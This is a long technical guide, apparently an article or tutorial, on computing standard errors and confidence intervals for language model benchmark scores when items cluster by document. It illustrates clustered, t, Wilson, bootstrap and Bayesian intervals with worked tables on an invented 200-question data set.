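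Ignoring the correlation can also mislead people who compare models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, compared four ways to measure uncertainty on question-answering tests and a test of AI agents: ordinary intervals, resampling of single items, resampling of whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation at each level of the data. The first two methods, which ignore the grouping, gave biased estimates and could make chance differences between models look real. Correlation alone makes a score less stable without shifting its average, so the bias presumably has another cause, such as unequal numbers of items per group.

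Resampling whole clusters also gave estimates that changed a lot with the amount of data. On the agent test, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is a reason to prefer hierarchical models when data are scarce, though they take more work and require more assumptions than a corrected standard error.

### A high ρ does not always call for a correction

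Any grouping that separates easy items from hard ones will produce a positive ρ, even if nobody sampled the groups. MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Qiu treated these as clusters and got a ρ of 0.40. In one experiment, each test contained all the problems from 12 combinations, so the mix changed from test to test. The standard deviation of the score was 2.87 times as large as with a fixed mix, close to the 3.14 predicted from the design effect. But when every test had the same mix, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time and needed no widening.

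Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject, so a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of nearly 1.9. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in the test's top ten. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably when questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when subjects were treated as clusters. Six is the right count if the ranking should hold in other subjects, but four is right if the ranking only covers these 14.

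Differences between the groups in an experiment can inflate ρ in the same way. *Who Gets Named* split its prompts into two groups to compare languages. Pooling the groups counted the difference between them as variation between prompts and gave a design effect of 5.35, compared with 3.83 when it was computed within each group.

### When the correction is negligible

The correction depends on the product ρ(B − 1). If this product is below about 0.1, the corrected interval is less than 5% wider than the binomial one. That requires ρ to be below 0.05 with three items per document, and below about 0.005 with 20. With one item per document, the product is zero and the binomial interval needs no correction.

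Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to prompts they write themselves, has close to one item per cluster because few prompts recur. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) corrected the variance for any correlation between judgments of the same prompt. The median ratio of corrected to ordinary variance was 1.000, and the ratio was below 1.001 in 99% of the comparisons.

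In other cases the correction is small but worth making. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals in pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background literature. Allowing for the shared literature made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, depending on the model. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples because the gaps between the models were large even compared with the wider intervals.

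## Computing the clustered standard error

Correcting the standard error with the design effect requires an estimate of ρ, and the correction is awkward to apply when documents supply different numbers of items. Social scientists use a formula that works directly from the scores, without ρ. Miller recommends it for language model tests, and a small spreadsheet is enough to compute it.

### The formula on the invented data set

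1. Subtract the overall mean from each item's score. The result is the item's residual. With a mean of 0.82, a right answer has a residual of 0.18 and a wrong one has −0.82.
2. Add up the residuals within each document.
3. Square these sums and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

In symbols, with s for the score of one item and s̄ for the overall mean:

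clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over documents of [ Σ over the document's items of (s − s̄) ]² )

For a document with 20 questions, the residuals sum to the number of right answers minus 16.4, the number the model would get right at its overall accuracy.

| Document | Right out of 20 | Sum of residuals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.6 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 19 | 2.6 | 6.76 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.6 | 6.76 |
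| 4 | 18 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 18 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 16 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 15 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 12 | −4.4 | 19.36 |
| 10 | 10 | −6.4 | 40.96 |
| Total | 164 | 0 | 94.40 |

The square root of 94.40 is 9.72, and dividing by 200 gives 0.0486, or 4.86 points. The binomial standard error is 2.7 points.

### Why it works

Let μ be the true accuracy over the source. The error in the score, multiplied by n, is the sum of (s − μ) over all the items. Adding this up one document at a time gives ten subtotals. If the tester drew the documents independently, the subtotals are independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. This holds no matter how strongly the items within a document are correlated.

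Each document's subtotal is zero on average over repeated draws, so its variance is the average value of its square. The formula uses the one square we have for each document and replaces the unknown μ with s̄. One square is a very poor estimate of a single document's variance, but the errors largely cancel when we add the squares from many documents, so the sum is a good estimate of the total variance. The method therefore needs a fair number of documents.

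The square of a document's summed residuals contains the square of each residual plus the products of all pairs of residuals from different items. The binomial formula omits these products. Over the ten documents, the squared residuals add up to 29.52 and the products to 64.88. The squared residuals alone give √29.52 / 200, which is the binomial standard error of 2.7 points. The products add up to a positive number when items from one document tend to be right or wrong together. If accuracy varies less between documents than it would by chance, the products add up to a negative number, and the clustered standard error is smaller than the binomial one. With few documents this is usually an accident, and reporting the larger figure is safer.

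Miller derives the formula from a linear regression of the scores on a constant alone, so any statistics package that offers clustered standard errors for regressions can do the calculation.

### The correction for the number of documents

The residuals in the table are measured from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled documents than the true accuracy does. The ten sums add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth. The total of their squares is therefore too small on average. Multiplying the variance by m/(m − 1) corrects this exactly when m documents supply equal numbers of items. Here the factor is 10/9, which raises the standard error from 4.86 to 5.12 points.

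The result equals the ordinary standard error of the ten document accuracies. Their standard deviation is 16.2 points, and 16.2 / √10 is 5.12. The two calculations agree because, with B items per document, a document's sum of residuals is B times the difference between its accuracy and the mean, and the B cancels when we divide by n. A tester with equal-sized documents can therefore average within each document and treat the averages as independent measurements, without special software.

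Miller's formula for independent questions divides by n − 1, but his clustered formula has no similar correction for the number of clusters. Such a correction would raise the standard error by only 0.1% for the 588 passages in DROP, but by 5% for ten documents and 22% for three. With one document, the correction can't help, because the residuals add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

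An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 82% runs from 72.0% to 92.0%, nearly twice as wide as the binomial one. (With ten documents, 1.96 is itself too small a multiplier.)

### Documents of different sizes

When sizes differ, the mean over items and the mean over documents need different standard errors. One formula covers both. Give each document a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and let a be its accuracy and ā the weighted mean:

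standard error = √( m/(m − 1) × Σ w²(a − ā)² )

For the mean over items, each document's weight w is its share of the items, which gives Miller's formula with the correction. For the mean over documents, every w is 1/m, where m is the number of documents. The formula uses only each document's accuracy and item count, so a reader can apply it to a published table of results per document.

If the tester had written 60 questions about document 10 instead of 20, and the model had still got half of them right, the mean over items would fall to 76.7% and its standard error would rise from 5.1 points to 8.0. The 40 extra questions would make the score less precise because a quarter of all the questions would then come from one unusual document, which would supply 77% of the sum of the squares. The mean over documents would still be 82%, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

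Even the 8.0 is less reliable than it looks, because a document this large pulls the overall mean towards its own mean. This shrinks the document's residuals, and the factor m/(m − 1) no longer corrects for that exactly. When one or two documents supply much of the test, the tester should report this and consider capping the number of items per document.

Some tests give groups equal weight by design. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate software, proposes averaging the success rate within each app before combining apps. It computes intervals by resampling test scenarios separately within each app. The list of apps stays fixed, so the intervals cover only new scenarios in the same apps. A reader who wants intervals that also cover other apps would need to treat the apps as the clusters.

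### Several answers to the same item

Many testers run a model several times on each question because its answers vary. Five runs of the 200 questions produce 1,000 answers, but still 200 questions and ten documents. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from the averages, and Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* repeats this advice for tests where the model reasons step by step. The binomial formula with n = 1,000 would give a standard error of 1.2 points, and 100 runs would reduce it to 0.3 points even if the model gave identical answers every time.

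If the tester clusters on documents and every item has the same number of runs, averaging each item's runs first doesn't change the standard error, because keeping the runs separate multiplies the sums of residuals and the number of scores by the same factor. If some runs crashed, averaging first keeps the items equally weighted.

The score now depends on the choice of documents, the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. With m documents, B items from each and K runs per item, the variance of the score is

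(document variance)/m + (item variance)/(mB) + (answer variance)/(mBK)

Suppose, as before, that the model's answers vary on only 30 of the 200 questions, and that it gets each of those right half the time. The answer variance is then 30 × 0.25 / 200, or 0.0375. The variance estimates in the previous section were 0.0197 between documents and 0.1305 within them. The within-document variance includes the answer variance, so subtracting 0.0375 leaves 0.0930 for the items.

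| Source of chance | Variance | Divided by | Contribution with one run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of documents | 0.0197 | 10 | 0.00197 | 75% |
| Choice of items | 0.0930 | 200 | 0.00047 | 18% |
| Randomness of answers | 0.0375 | 200 × K | 0.00019 | 7% |

More runs reduce only the last row. Five runs would lower the standard error from 5.1 points to 5.0, and infinitely many would lower it to 4.9. Ten more documents with 20 questions each would lower it to about 3.6, using the same compute as one extra run.

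Repeated runs help more when the items are independent and the model's score on a question often changes from run to run. Miller gives an example in which the questions are not grouped by document and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

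Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) tested ways to handle repeated runs on simulated data, with 200 independent inputs and a true accuracy of 70%. With five runs per input, 95% intervals computed from the input averages contained the true accuracy in 94.7% of 2,000 trials and were less than half as wide as intervals from a single run. But repeated answers to the same input had a correlation of only 0.025 in the simulation, so each extra run narrowed the interval almost as much as a new input would have. For real models on MMLU-Pro, Indeed's estimates of this correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, even unlimited runs would make the interval only 5% narrower than a single run would.

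Taking the most common of the five answers instead of their average produced intervals that almost never contained 70%, because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question and there are two possible answers, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. That figure is right only for someone who will use the model with a vote.

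Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a substitute for more runs. In his example, each question has two possible answers, and the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the answer variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

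### How random the answers are in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these components on a large scale, mainly in the difference between two models given the same test. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation from the model's answers "prediction noise". On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per model to each question, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. It was about six times as large in a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, where both models started from the same checkpoint. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task in that experiment would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

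Much of the data noise cancels when two similar models answer the same questions, so these ratios are a poor guide to a single model's score. Wang's fitted model of question difficulty is more useful for that. It implies that the two components are about equal, so unlimited runs on independent questions would cut the standard error by about 29%. If half of p(1 − p) were answer variance in the invented data set too, unlimited runs would lower its standard error from 5.1 points to 4.7, and most of what remained would come from the choice of documents.

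The split between prediction noise and data noise also depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total barely changed. This fits Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can move variance from the answers to the questions, and more runs can't reduce the variance from the questions.

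Separating the variance between items from the answer variance requires at least two runs per item and a correction for the small number of runs. Each item's average over K answers still contains 1/K of the answer variance, so the spread of these averages overstates the differences between items. Wang estimates the answer variance from the disagreement between runs and subtracts 1/K of it. Without this step, estimates from five runs on MATH500 were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the data noise in a paired comparison is so small. The standard error doesn't need this subtraction, since the remaining randomness is part of the score.

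Wang ignores clustering for simplicity and treats questions as independent. In a test built from documents, the choice of documents adds to the data noise, so the finding that prediction noise dominates may not hold for such a test.

### Prompt wording and the choice of judge

The clustered standard error doesn't reflect influences that shift every document's score equally. If an instruction's wording lowers the model's score by two points on every document, the overall mean also falls by two points, so the residuals and the clustered standard error stay the same. The same is true when a strict judge (a language model that grades the answers) lowers every document's score equally.

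In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the judge, the wording of the instructions and the temperature to measure how much each affected the results. In one safety test, three judges classified 141 model responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 43.9% of the variance. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The wordings were a language model's paraphrases of one instruction, so Messing regards the estimate for wording as a lower bound.

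In this test, standard errors from a single setup were 43% too small. The ordinary 95% intervals based on them had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for Messing's wider intervals. When judges rated political ideology on a five-point scale, the ordinary intervals had only 49% coverage.

The 43.9% is easy to misread because disagreement about particular items partly averages out as items are added. Messing projects that doubling the items would reduce the variance in the safety test by 38.7%. Adding items can't reduce the variance from effects that shift every item at once, such as a judge's general strictness or the overall effect of a wording. Because of these shifts, ordinary intervals in Messing's simulations narrow around a slightly wrong score as tests grow, so their coverage gets worse.

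Messing reports that the ordinary standard error was 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with no judge. But the corrected standard error also includes variation from the choice of model, which someone measuring one named model doesn't need to include. For single models, the ordinary intervals still had 93% coverage. Wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance.

In the invented data set, a wording effect with a standard deviation of two points would raise the standard error from 5.1 points to 5.5, so the documents matter much more. With 100 documents, the same effect would raise it from 1.6 points to 2.6. Averaging over wordings divides the variance of this effect by the number of wordings, so a tester with many documents should try several wordings, and several judges if the test uses them. If the interval is only meant to cover one fixed prompt and one fixed judge, one of each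 is enough, but the report should name both.

### Comparing two models on the same documents

Two models can be compared by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and applying the clustered formula to the differences. Suppose a second model gets 172 questions right on the invented test, or 86%, four points more than the first.

| Document | First model | Second model | Difference | Difference minus 0.8 | Square |
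|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | −1 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 16 | 15 | −1 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 2.2 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 5.2 | 27.04 |
| Total | 164 | 172 | 8 | 0 | 41.60 |

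Dividing the square root of 41.60 by 200 gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and multiplying the variance by 10/9 raises it to 3.4. A four-point lead with a standard error of 3.4 is weak evidence that the second model is better on other documents. The whole lead comes from documents 9 and 10, and the second model is slightly behind on the other eight.

Two shortcuts give the wrong standard error for the difference between the models. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests combines the two clustered standard errors, 5.1 and 2.9 points, into 5.9 points. This ignores the sampling error that the models share because they answered the same questions. Pairing the scores by question but ignoring which questions share a document gives about 2.4 points if the models disagree on 24 questions. That is too small because the second model's advantage is concentrated in a few documents.

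Miller also gives a formula that combines the two models' standard errors with the correlation between their scores. If the standard errors are clustered, the correlation must be between the models' document accuracies, which is 0.78 here. Using the correlation between item scores, 0.56, would give 4.2 points instead of 3.4.

With several runs, one averages each model's scores on an item before subtracting one model's average from the other's. Wang estimates that, without pairing, two models must differ by 12 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with enough averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

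When the item scores are unpublished, Wang suggests assuming that the standard error of the difference between two scores is about as large as that of a single score. In the invented example this gives 2.7 points, close to the 2.4 from pairing items. Neither figure accounts for items coming from the same documents.

### What current software does

Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can compute clustered standard errors if the tester requests them. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, most built-in scorers report accuracy and an unclustered standard error. Replacing that standard error with `stderr(cluster="document")` gives the clustered version, provided that every item's metadata has a field called "document". The guide's example clusters on a question's category, which is a mistake when the categories are a fixed list, as subject categories usually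 are.

UK AISI's reference manual, *inspect_ai.scorer*, lists two functions that compute confidence intervals, `ci` and `ci_wilson`. Both accept a cluster field and replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few clusters. `ci_wilson` converts the clustered variance into an effective sample size, which is about 56 for the invented data set. If the model gets every item right or every item wrong, `ci_wilson` uses the actual number of items instead. A model that answered all 200 items from ten documents correctly would therefore get an interval that is too narrow. Another function, `bootstrap_stderr`, has no cluster option.

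The manual doesn't specify whether `stderr` includes the m/(m − 1) correction. A tester can find out by entering the invented data set and checking whether the result is 4.86 or 5.12 points.

Inspect averages repeated runs of an item by default. If the tester turns this off, Inspect's standard metrics treat every answer as a separate score, and an unclustered standard error will be too small. Another widely used framework, lm-evaluation-harness, keeps only the first answer to each item by default, as its *Scoring and metrics* explains. A tester who runs each item five times therefore has to select "mean" to use all five answers.

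*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a small Python library that computes intervals from a table of item scores. Its function `cluster_ci` resamples whole clusters, which is appropriate when items come from the same documents. The example in the library's documentation groups repeated answers to one item, so anyone who copies it will cluster by item instead of by document. The function for comparing two models, `compare`, works on single items and has no documented cluster option. Passing `cluster_ci` the difference between the models' scores on each item, along with the document labels, should give a suitable interval.

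### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Most mistakes produce a standard error that looks reasonable. The table shows roughly what a tester would get from five runs of the invented test if the model's answers vary as described above.

| What the tester did | Standard error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered on document | 5.0 points | The number of clusters is 10 |
| Clustered on item, or resampled single items | 2.4 points | The number of clusters is 200, or the software never asked for document labels |
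| Treated all 1,000 answers as independent | 1.2 points | The figure keeps falling towards zero as runs are added |
| Clustered on run | 0.6 points | The number of clusters is 5, and the figure is zero if the answers never change |

Clustering on items instead of documents is the easiest of these mistakes to miss, because the output may well be labelled "clustered". It accounts for correlation between repeated answers to the same item, but not between items from the same document. With one run per item, each cluster contains a single answer, so the result is almost identical to the binomial standard error.

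Faulty labels cause a similar problem. If five House transcripts and five Senate transcripts are both numbered 1 to 5, the software merges them into five clusters. If a program cut the transcripts into chunks and gave each chunk its own label, the software will find far too many clusters. Comparing the number of clusters with the number of transcripts reveals both errors.

A tester can also shuffle the document labels among the items at random and recompute the standard error, repeating this a few dozen times. For the invented data set with one run, the standard error is 5.1 points with the real labels and should average a little under 3 with shuffled labels. If real and shuffled labels give about the same standard error, either the model is equally good on all the documents or the software isn't using the labels.

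## Intervals when there are only a few documents

A confidence interval can be too narrow even when the clustered standard error is correct. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score works well with hundreds of documents, but with 5 to 30 it contains the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

### Why 1.96 is too small

Part of the problem is that measuring residuals from the sample's own mean biases the variance estimate downward. Multiplying the estimate by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of documents, removes this bias. Software that omits the factor gives a standard error about 11% too small with five documents and 5% too small with ten.

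The correction factor makes the variance estimate right on average, but any single estimate from a few documents is still very rough. If document accuracies are normally distributed, the estimate is typically off by about 71% with five documents, 47% with ten and 26% with thirty. These errors reduce coverage on average, because an interval that is 20% too narrow loses about 7 points of coverage, while one that is 20% too wide gains only about 3.

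| Documents | Coverage with 1.96, factor left out | Coverage with 1.96, factor included | Multiplier that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 30 | 93.6% | 94.0% | 2.05 |

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the economists Cameron and Miller for a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters. It puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, slightly higher than the table implies.

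The table assumes that document accuracies follow a bell curve, but accuracies near 100% don't. A model that averages 90% can score at most 10 points above its average on any document, but it can score far below it on a few. If a sample happens to include none of those low-scoring documents, it overestimates the mean and underestimates the spread, so the interval is too high and too narrow.

In the source where one transcript in ten is garbled, the model gets 85% on clean transcripts and 45% on garbled ones, so its true accuracy is 81%. If the tester asks 100 questions about each of ten transcripts, about 35% of such samples contain no garbled transcript. A typical one of these gives a score of 85% with a standard error of 1.1 points. Even with a multiplier of 2.26, the interval runs only from 82.4% to 87.6%, which misses the true accuracy. Overall coverage is about 70%, and no formula can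 fix this from the scores alone, because the samples with no garbled transcript contain no evidence that garbled transcripts exist.

### A larger multiplier

The usual remedy for a noisy variance estimate is Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tester replaces 1.96 with the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of documents. The last column of the table lists these multipliers. For the invented data set, the margin of error is 2.262 × 5.12 = 11.6 points, so the interval runs from 70.4% to 93.6%.

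The degrees of freedom depend on the number of documents. With 200 items from 10 documents, a program that counts items would use 199 degrees of freedom instead of 9, which gives a multiplier of 1.97, barely above the 1.96 from the normal distribution. If the tester deliberately drew five House and five Senate transcripts, the degrees of freedom drop to 8 and the multiplier is 2.31.

Survey statisticians have long worked this way. The default interval for a proportion in SAS's widely used survey program uses the t distribution, with degrees of freedom taken from the sampling design, according to its manual, *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*.

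The t interval is exact only if the document accuracies follow a normal distribution. It is also symmetric, so it can run past 100% for high scores. Bowyer and colleagues note that the method needs the estimated variance to be independent of the mean, which is false for right-or-wrong scores. They tried t intervals for the difference between two models on independent items. Coverage improved, but on the smallest tests, which had as few as three items, the intervals were more than 100 points wide, and they concluded that t intervals were not useful. With ten documents of 20 items, by contrast, the t interval is 23 points wide, which is imprecise but still informative.

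A variant keeps the limits between 0% and 100% by working with the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The tester divides the standard error by p(1 − p), multiplies by t, adds the result to and subtracts it from the log-odds of p, and converts the two limits back. For the invented data set this gives 67.5% to 90.9%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends an interval of this type for the mean of 15 to 100 independent scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. Document accuracies are roughly scores of that kind, but ten documents are fewer than Arawjo's minimum, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

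### A Wilson interval on a smaller sample

The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from that candidate accuracy instead of from the score. A candidate of 70% has a larger standard error than one of 90%, so for a high score the interval reaches further down than up. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends it to clustered data by replacing the number of items with the effective sample size. A further adjustment allows for the small number of documents:

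1. Divide p(1 − p) by the square of the clustered standard error. This is the effective sample size: 0.1476 / 0.00262 = 56.3.
2. Multiply by (1.96/t)², with t taken at m − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten documents the factor is 0.751, which leaves n* = 42.3.
3. Use n* as the number of items in the Wilson formula, with z = 1.96:

centre = (n*p + z²/2) / (n* + z²)

half-width = z × √( n*p(1 − p) + z²/4 ) / (n* + z²)

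The interval is centred at 79.3% with a half-width of 11.4 points, so it runs from 67.9% to 90.7%. It is about as wide as the t interval, but its centre is about 2.5 points lower.

Korn and Graubard introduced the method in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) to use binomial intervals on survey data. In step 2, they used the t value for n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96, which Dean and Pagano proposed in 2015. The choice hardly matters here, since Korn and Graubard's version gives an n* of 42.8. A tester can skip step 2 and replace z with t in the Wilson formula, which gives exactly the same interval as Dean and Pagano's version.

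When accuracy varies less between documents than it would by chance, n* can exceed the number of items. SAS then uses the actual number of items, as Korn and Graubard advised.

### Corrections from econometrics

Economists often have data from only a few states or schools, and Qiu lists two of their methods for this situation. One is a correction called CR2, which Bell and McCaffrey introduced in 2002. For a plain mean over items, it divides each document's squared sum of residuals by one minus the document's share of the items. This gives the factor m/(m − 1) again when all documents have the same number of items, and otherwise it accounts for a large document's greater influence on the overall mean. If document 10 had 60 questions instead of 20, CR2 would raise the standard error from 8.0 points to 8.6.

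Another method is the wild cluster bootstrap. For example, to test whether the true accuracy could be 70%, the tester calculates the difference between each document's accuracy and 70%, randomly flips the signs of these differences with one coin toss per document, and recomputes the t statistic. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the statistic gets by chance if the true accuracy is 70%. The confidence interval contains every accuracy that the test does not reject.

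With five documents, a sign-flipping test has only 32 patterns of signs, so its smallest possible p-value is 2 in 32, or 6.3%. The test therefore can't reject any value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval includes every possible accuracy. The test also assumes that documents are as likely to be far above the mean as far below it, which is false for a model that scores 95%.

### Resampling whole documents

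A bootstrap estimates the spread of a score by drawing new samples from the data. In the cluster bootstrap, the tester draws ten documents at random from the ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all the items from each drawn document, computes the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled scores. In the hierarchical bootstrap, the tester also redraws the items within each drawn document.

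For the invented data set, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 72% to 91%. The method allows for skew, so the interval extends further below the estimate than above it. But the resampled scores have a standard deviation of only 4.9 points, the same as the clustered standard error without the factor m/(m − 1), and the method has no equivalent of the t multiplier. The interval is therefore about as narrow as the one it is meant to improve on.

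The hierarchical bootstrap gives an interval of about 71% to 92%. It is wider because the observed document accuracies already vary partly with which questions the tester drew, and redrawing the questions adds that variation again. The extra width shrinks as the number of items per document grows, and would be almost zero with 180 items per document.

Both methods fail when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the model gets every item right, every resample scores 100% and the interval is a single point. Anglin proposes adding a pseudo-document with one right and one wrong item before resampling. This has a noticeable effect with three items per document but little with 20, and in the invented data set it moves both limits by less than half a percentage point. If the model had got all 200 items right, the cluster bootstrap with a pseudo-document would give a lower limit of 98.2%, practically the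 same as that of a Wilson interval for 200 independent items.

Qiu measured the coverage of the cluster bootstrap on real model answers. In tests of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In tests of 40 SWE-bench tasks, it fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four and 53% with two. It was zero with one repository, because the bootstrap had no other repositories to draw. Some of the shortfall on SWE-bench arose because drawing repositories with equal probability lowered the scores by three to four points.

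### A Bayesian model of the documents

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a distribution of values considered plausible before seeing the data) and updates it. They use a beta-binomial model, in which the language model being tested has an overall accuracy θ. Each document's accuracy is drawn at random from a beta distribution with mean θ, and the number of right answers on the document is binomial. A second parameter, d, controls how much accuracy varies between documents. The intra-cluster correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so a small d means that accuracy varies a lot.

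Their prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Their prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1, which they write as Gamma(1, 1). The calculation takes a few lines of code:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of right answers on every document, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the pair's weight.
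3. Draw a new set of θ values from the 10,000, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new set.

The result is a credible interval, which contains θ with 95% probability given the model and the priors. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. Bowyer et al. nevertheless judge the credible interval by its coverage.

For the invented data set, these priors give an interval of about 59% to 88%. The lower limit is low mostly because the prior for d strongly favours very unequal documents. With a prior that treats all values of ρ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the interval would be about 65% to 89%. Ten documents contain so little information about ρ that the choice of prior moves the lower limit by about six percentage points.

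| Method | 95% interval for the invented data set |
|---|---|
| Binomial, ignoring documents | 76.7% to 87.3% |
| Clustered, 1.96, without m/(m − 1) | 72.5% to 91.5% |
| Clustered, 1.96, with m/(m − 1) | 72.0% to 92.0% |
| Clustered, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 70.4% to 93.6% |
| Log-odds, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 67.5% to 90.9% |
| Adjusted Wilson | 67.9% to 90.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | about 72% to 91% |
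| Hierarchical bootstrap | about 71% to 92% |
| Beta-binomial, priors of Bowyer et al. | about 59% to 88% |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior for ρ | about 65% to 89% |

Switching from the binomial interval to any of the others matters far more than choosing among them. But the other intervals' lower limits still differ by more than ten points, which would matter to someone who needs the model to be at least 65% accurate.

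### A simulation that favoured the Bayesian model

Bowyer and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. They drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 data sets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. In the clustered version, each data set also had a random d. They compared the beta-binomial model with the clustered standard error (using the 1.96 multiplier), bootstraps, and several methods that ignore clustering, including the Wilson interval. Only the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at all sizes. The clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow when the data sets were small.

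The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated accuracies and values of d were drawn from its priors. In that case, 95% credible intervals are mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of data sets on average. The result confirms that the code works, but it can't show how well the method works on data that the priors describe badly.

Bowyer et al. also tested the method with true accuracies that didn't follow its uniform prior. They drew the accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, and in other checks fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%. Coverage stayed close to ideal, so the method doesn't depend much on the prior for accuracy.

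As Bowyer et al. describe their checks, they changed only the accuracies and still drew d from its prior. That prior implies an average ρ of about 0.60, and 90% of the simulated data sets would have had a ρ between 0.25 and 0.95. Fewer than one in 700 would have had a ρ as low as the 0.131 of the invented data set. Measured values are often lower still, such as 0.034 for a typical system on SWE-bench Verified and roughly 0.09 on RACE-H. Bowyer et al. call their priors for model performance non-informative, which is fair for θ, but the prior for d is quite informative. With a few similar documents, it will make the interval too wide.

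The clustered standard error is also less reliable at such high correlations than it would be at a ρ of 0.1. When ρ is 0.6, the model gets nearly everything right on many documents and nearly everything wrong on others, so a handful of documents provides little information about its average accuracy.

### A simulation that favoured adjusted formulas

Anglin simulated a classifier that labels texts written by many people, so people take the place of documents. The population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90% and varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes ρ about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each size, with 5 to 50 people and an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

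With 30 texts per person, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. This interval is a relative of the Wilson interval that adds about two right and two wrong answers before applying the ordinary formula. The design effect here is about 4.2, so ignoring the grouping makes the standard error about half of what it should be, which implies almost the same coverage rate.

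| Method (20 people, about 30 texts each) | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull on the effective sample size | 93.0% |
| The same, also adjusted for degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with a pseudo-person | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with a pseudo-person | 94.7% |

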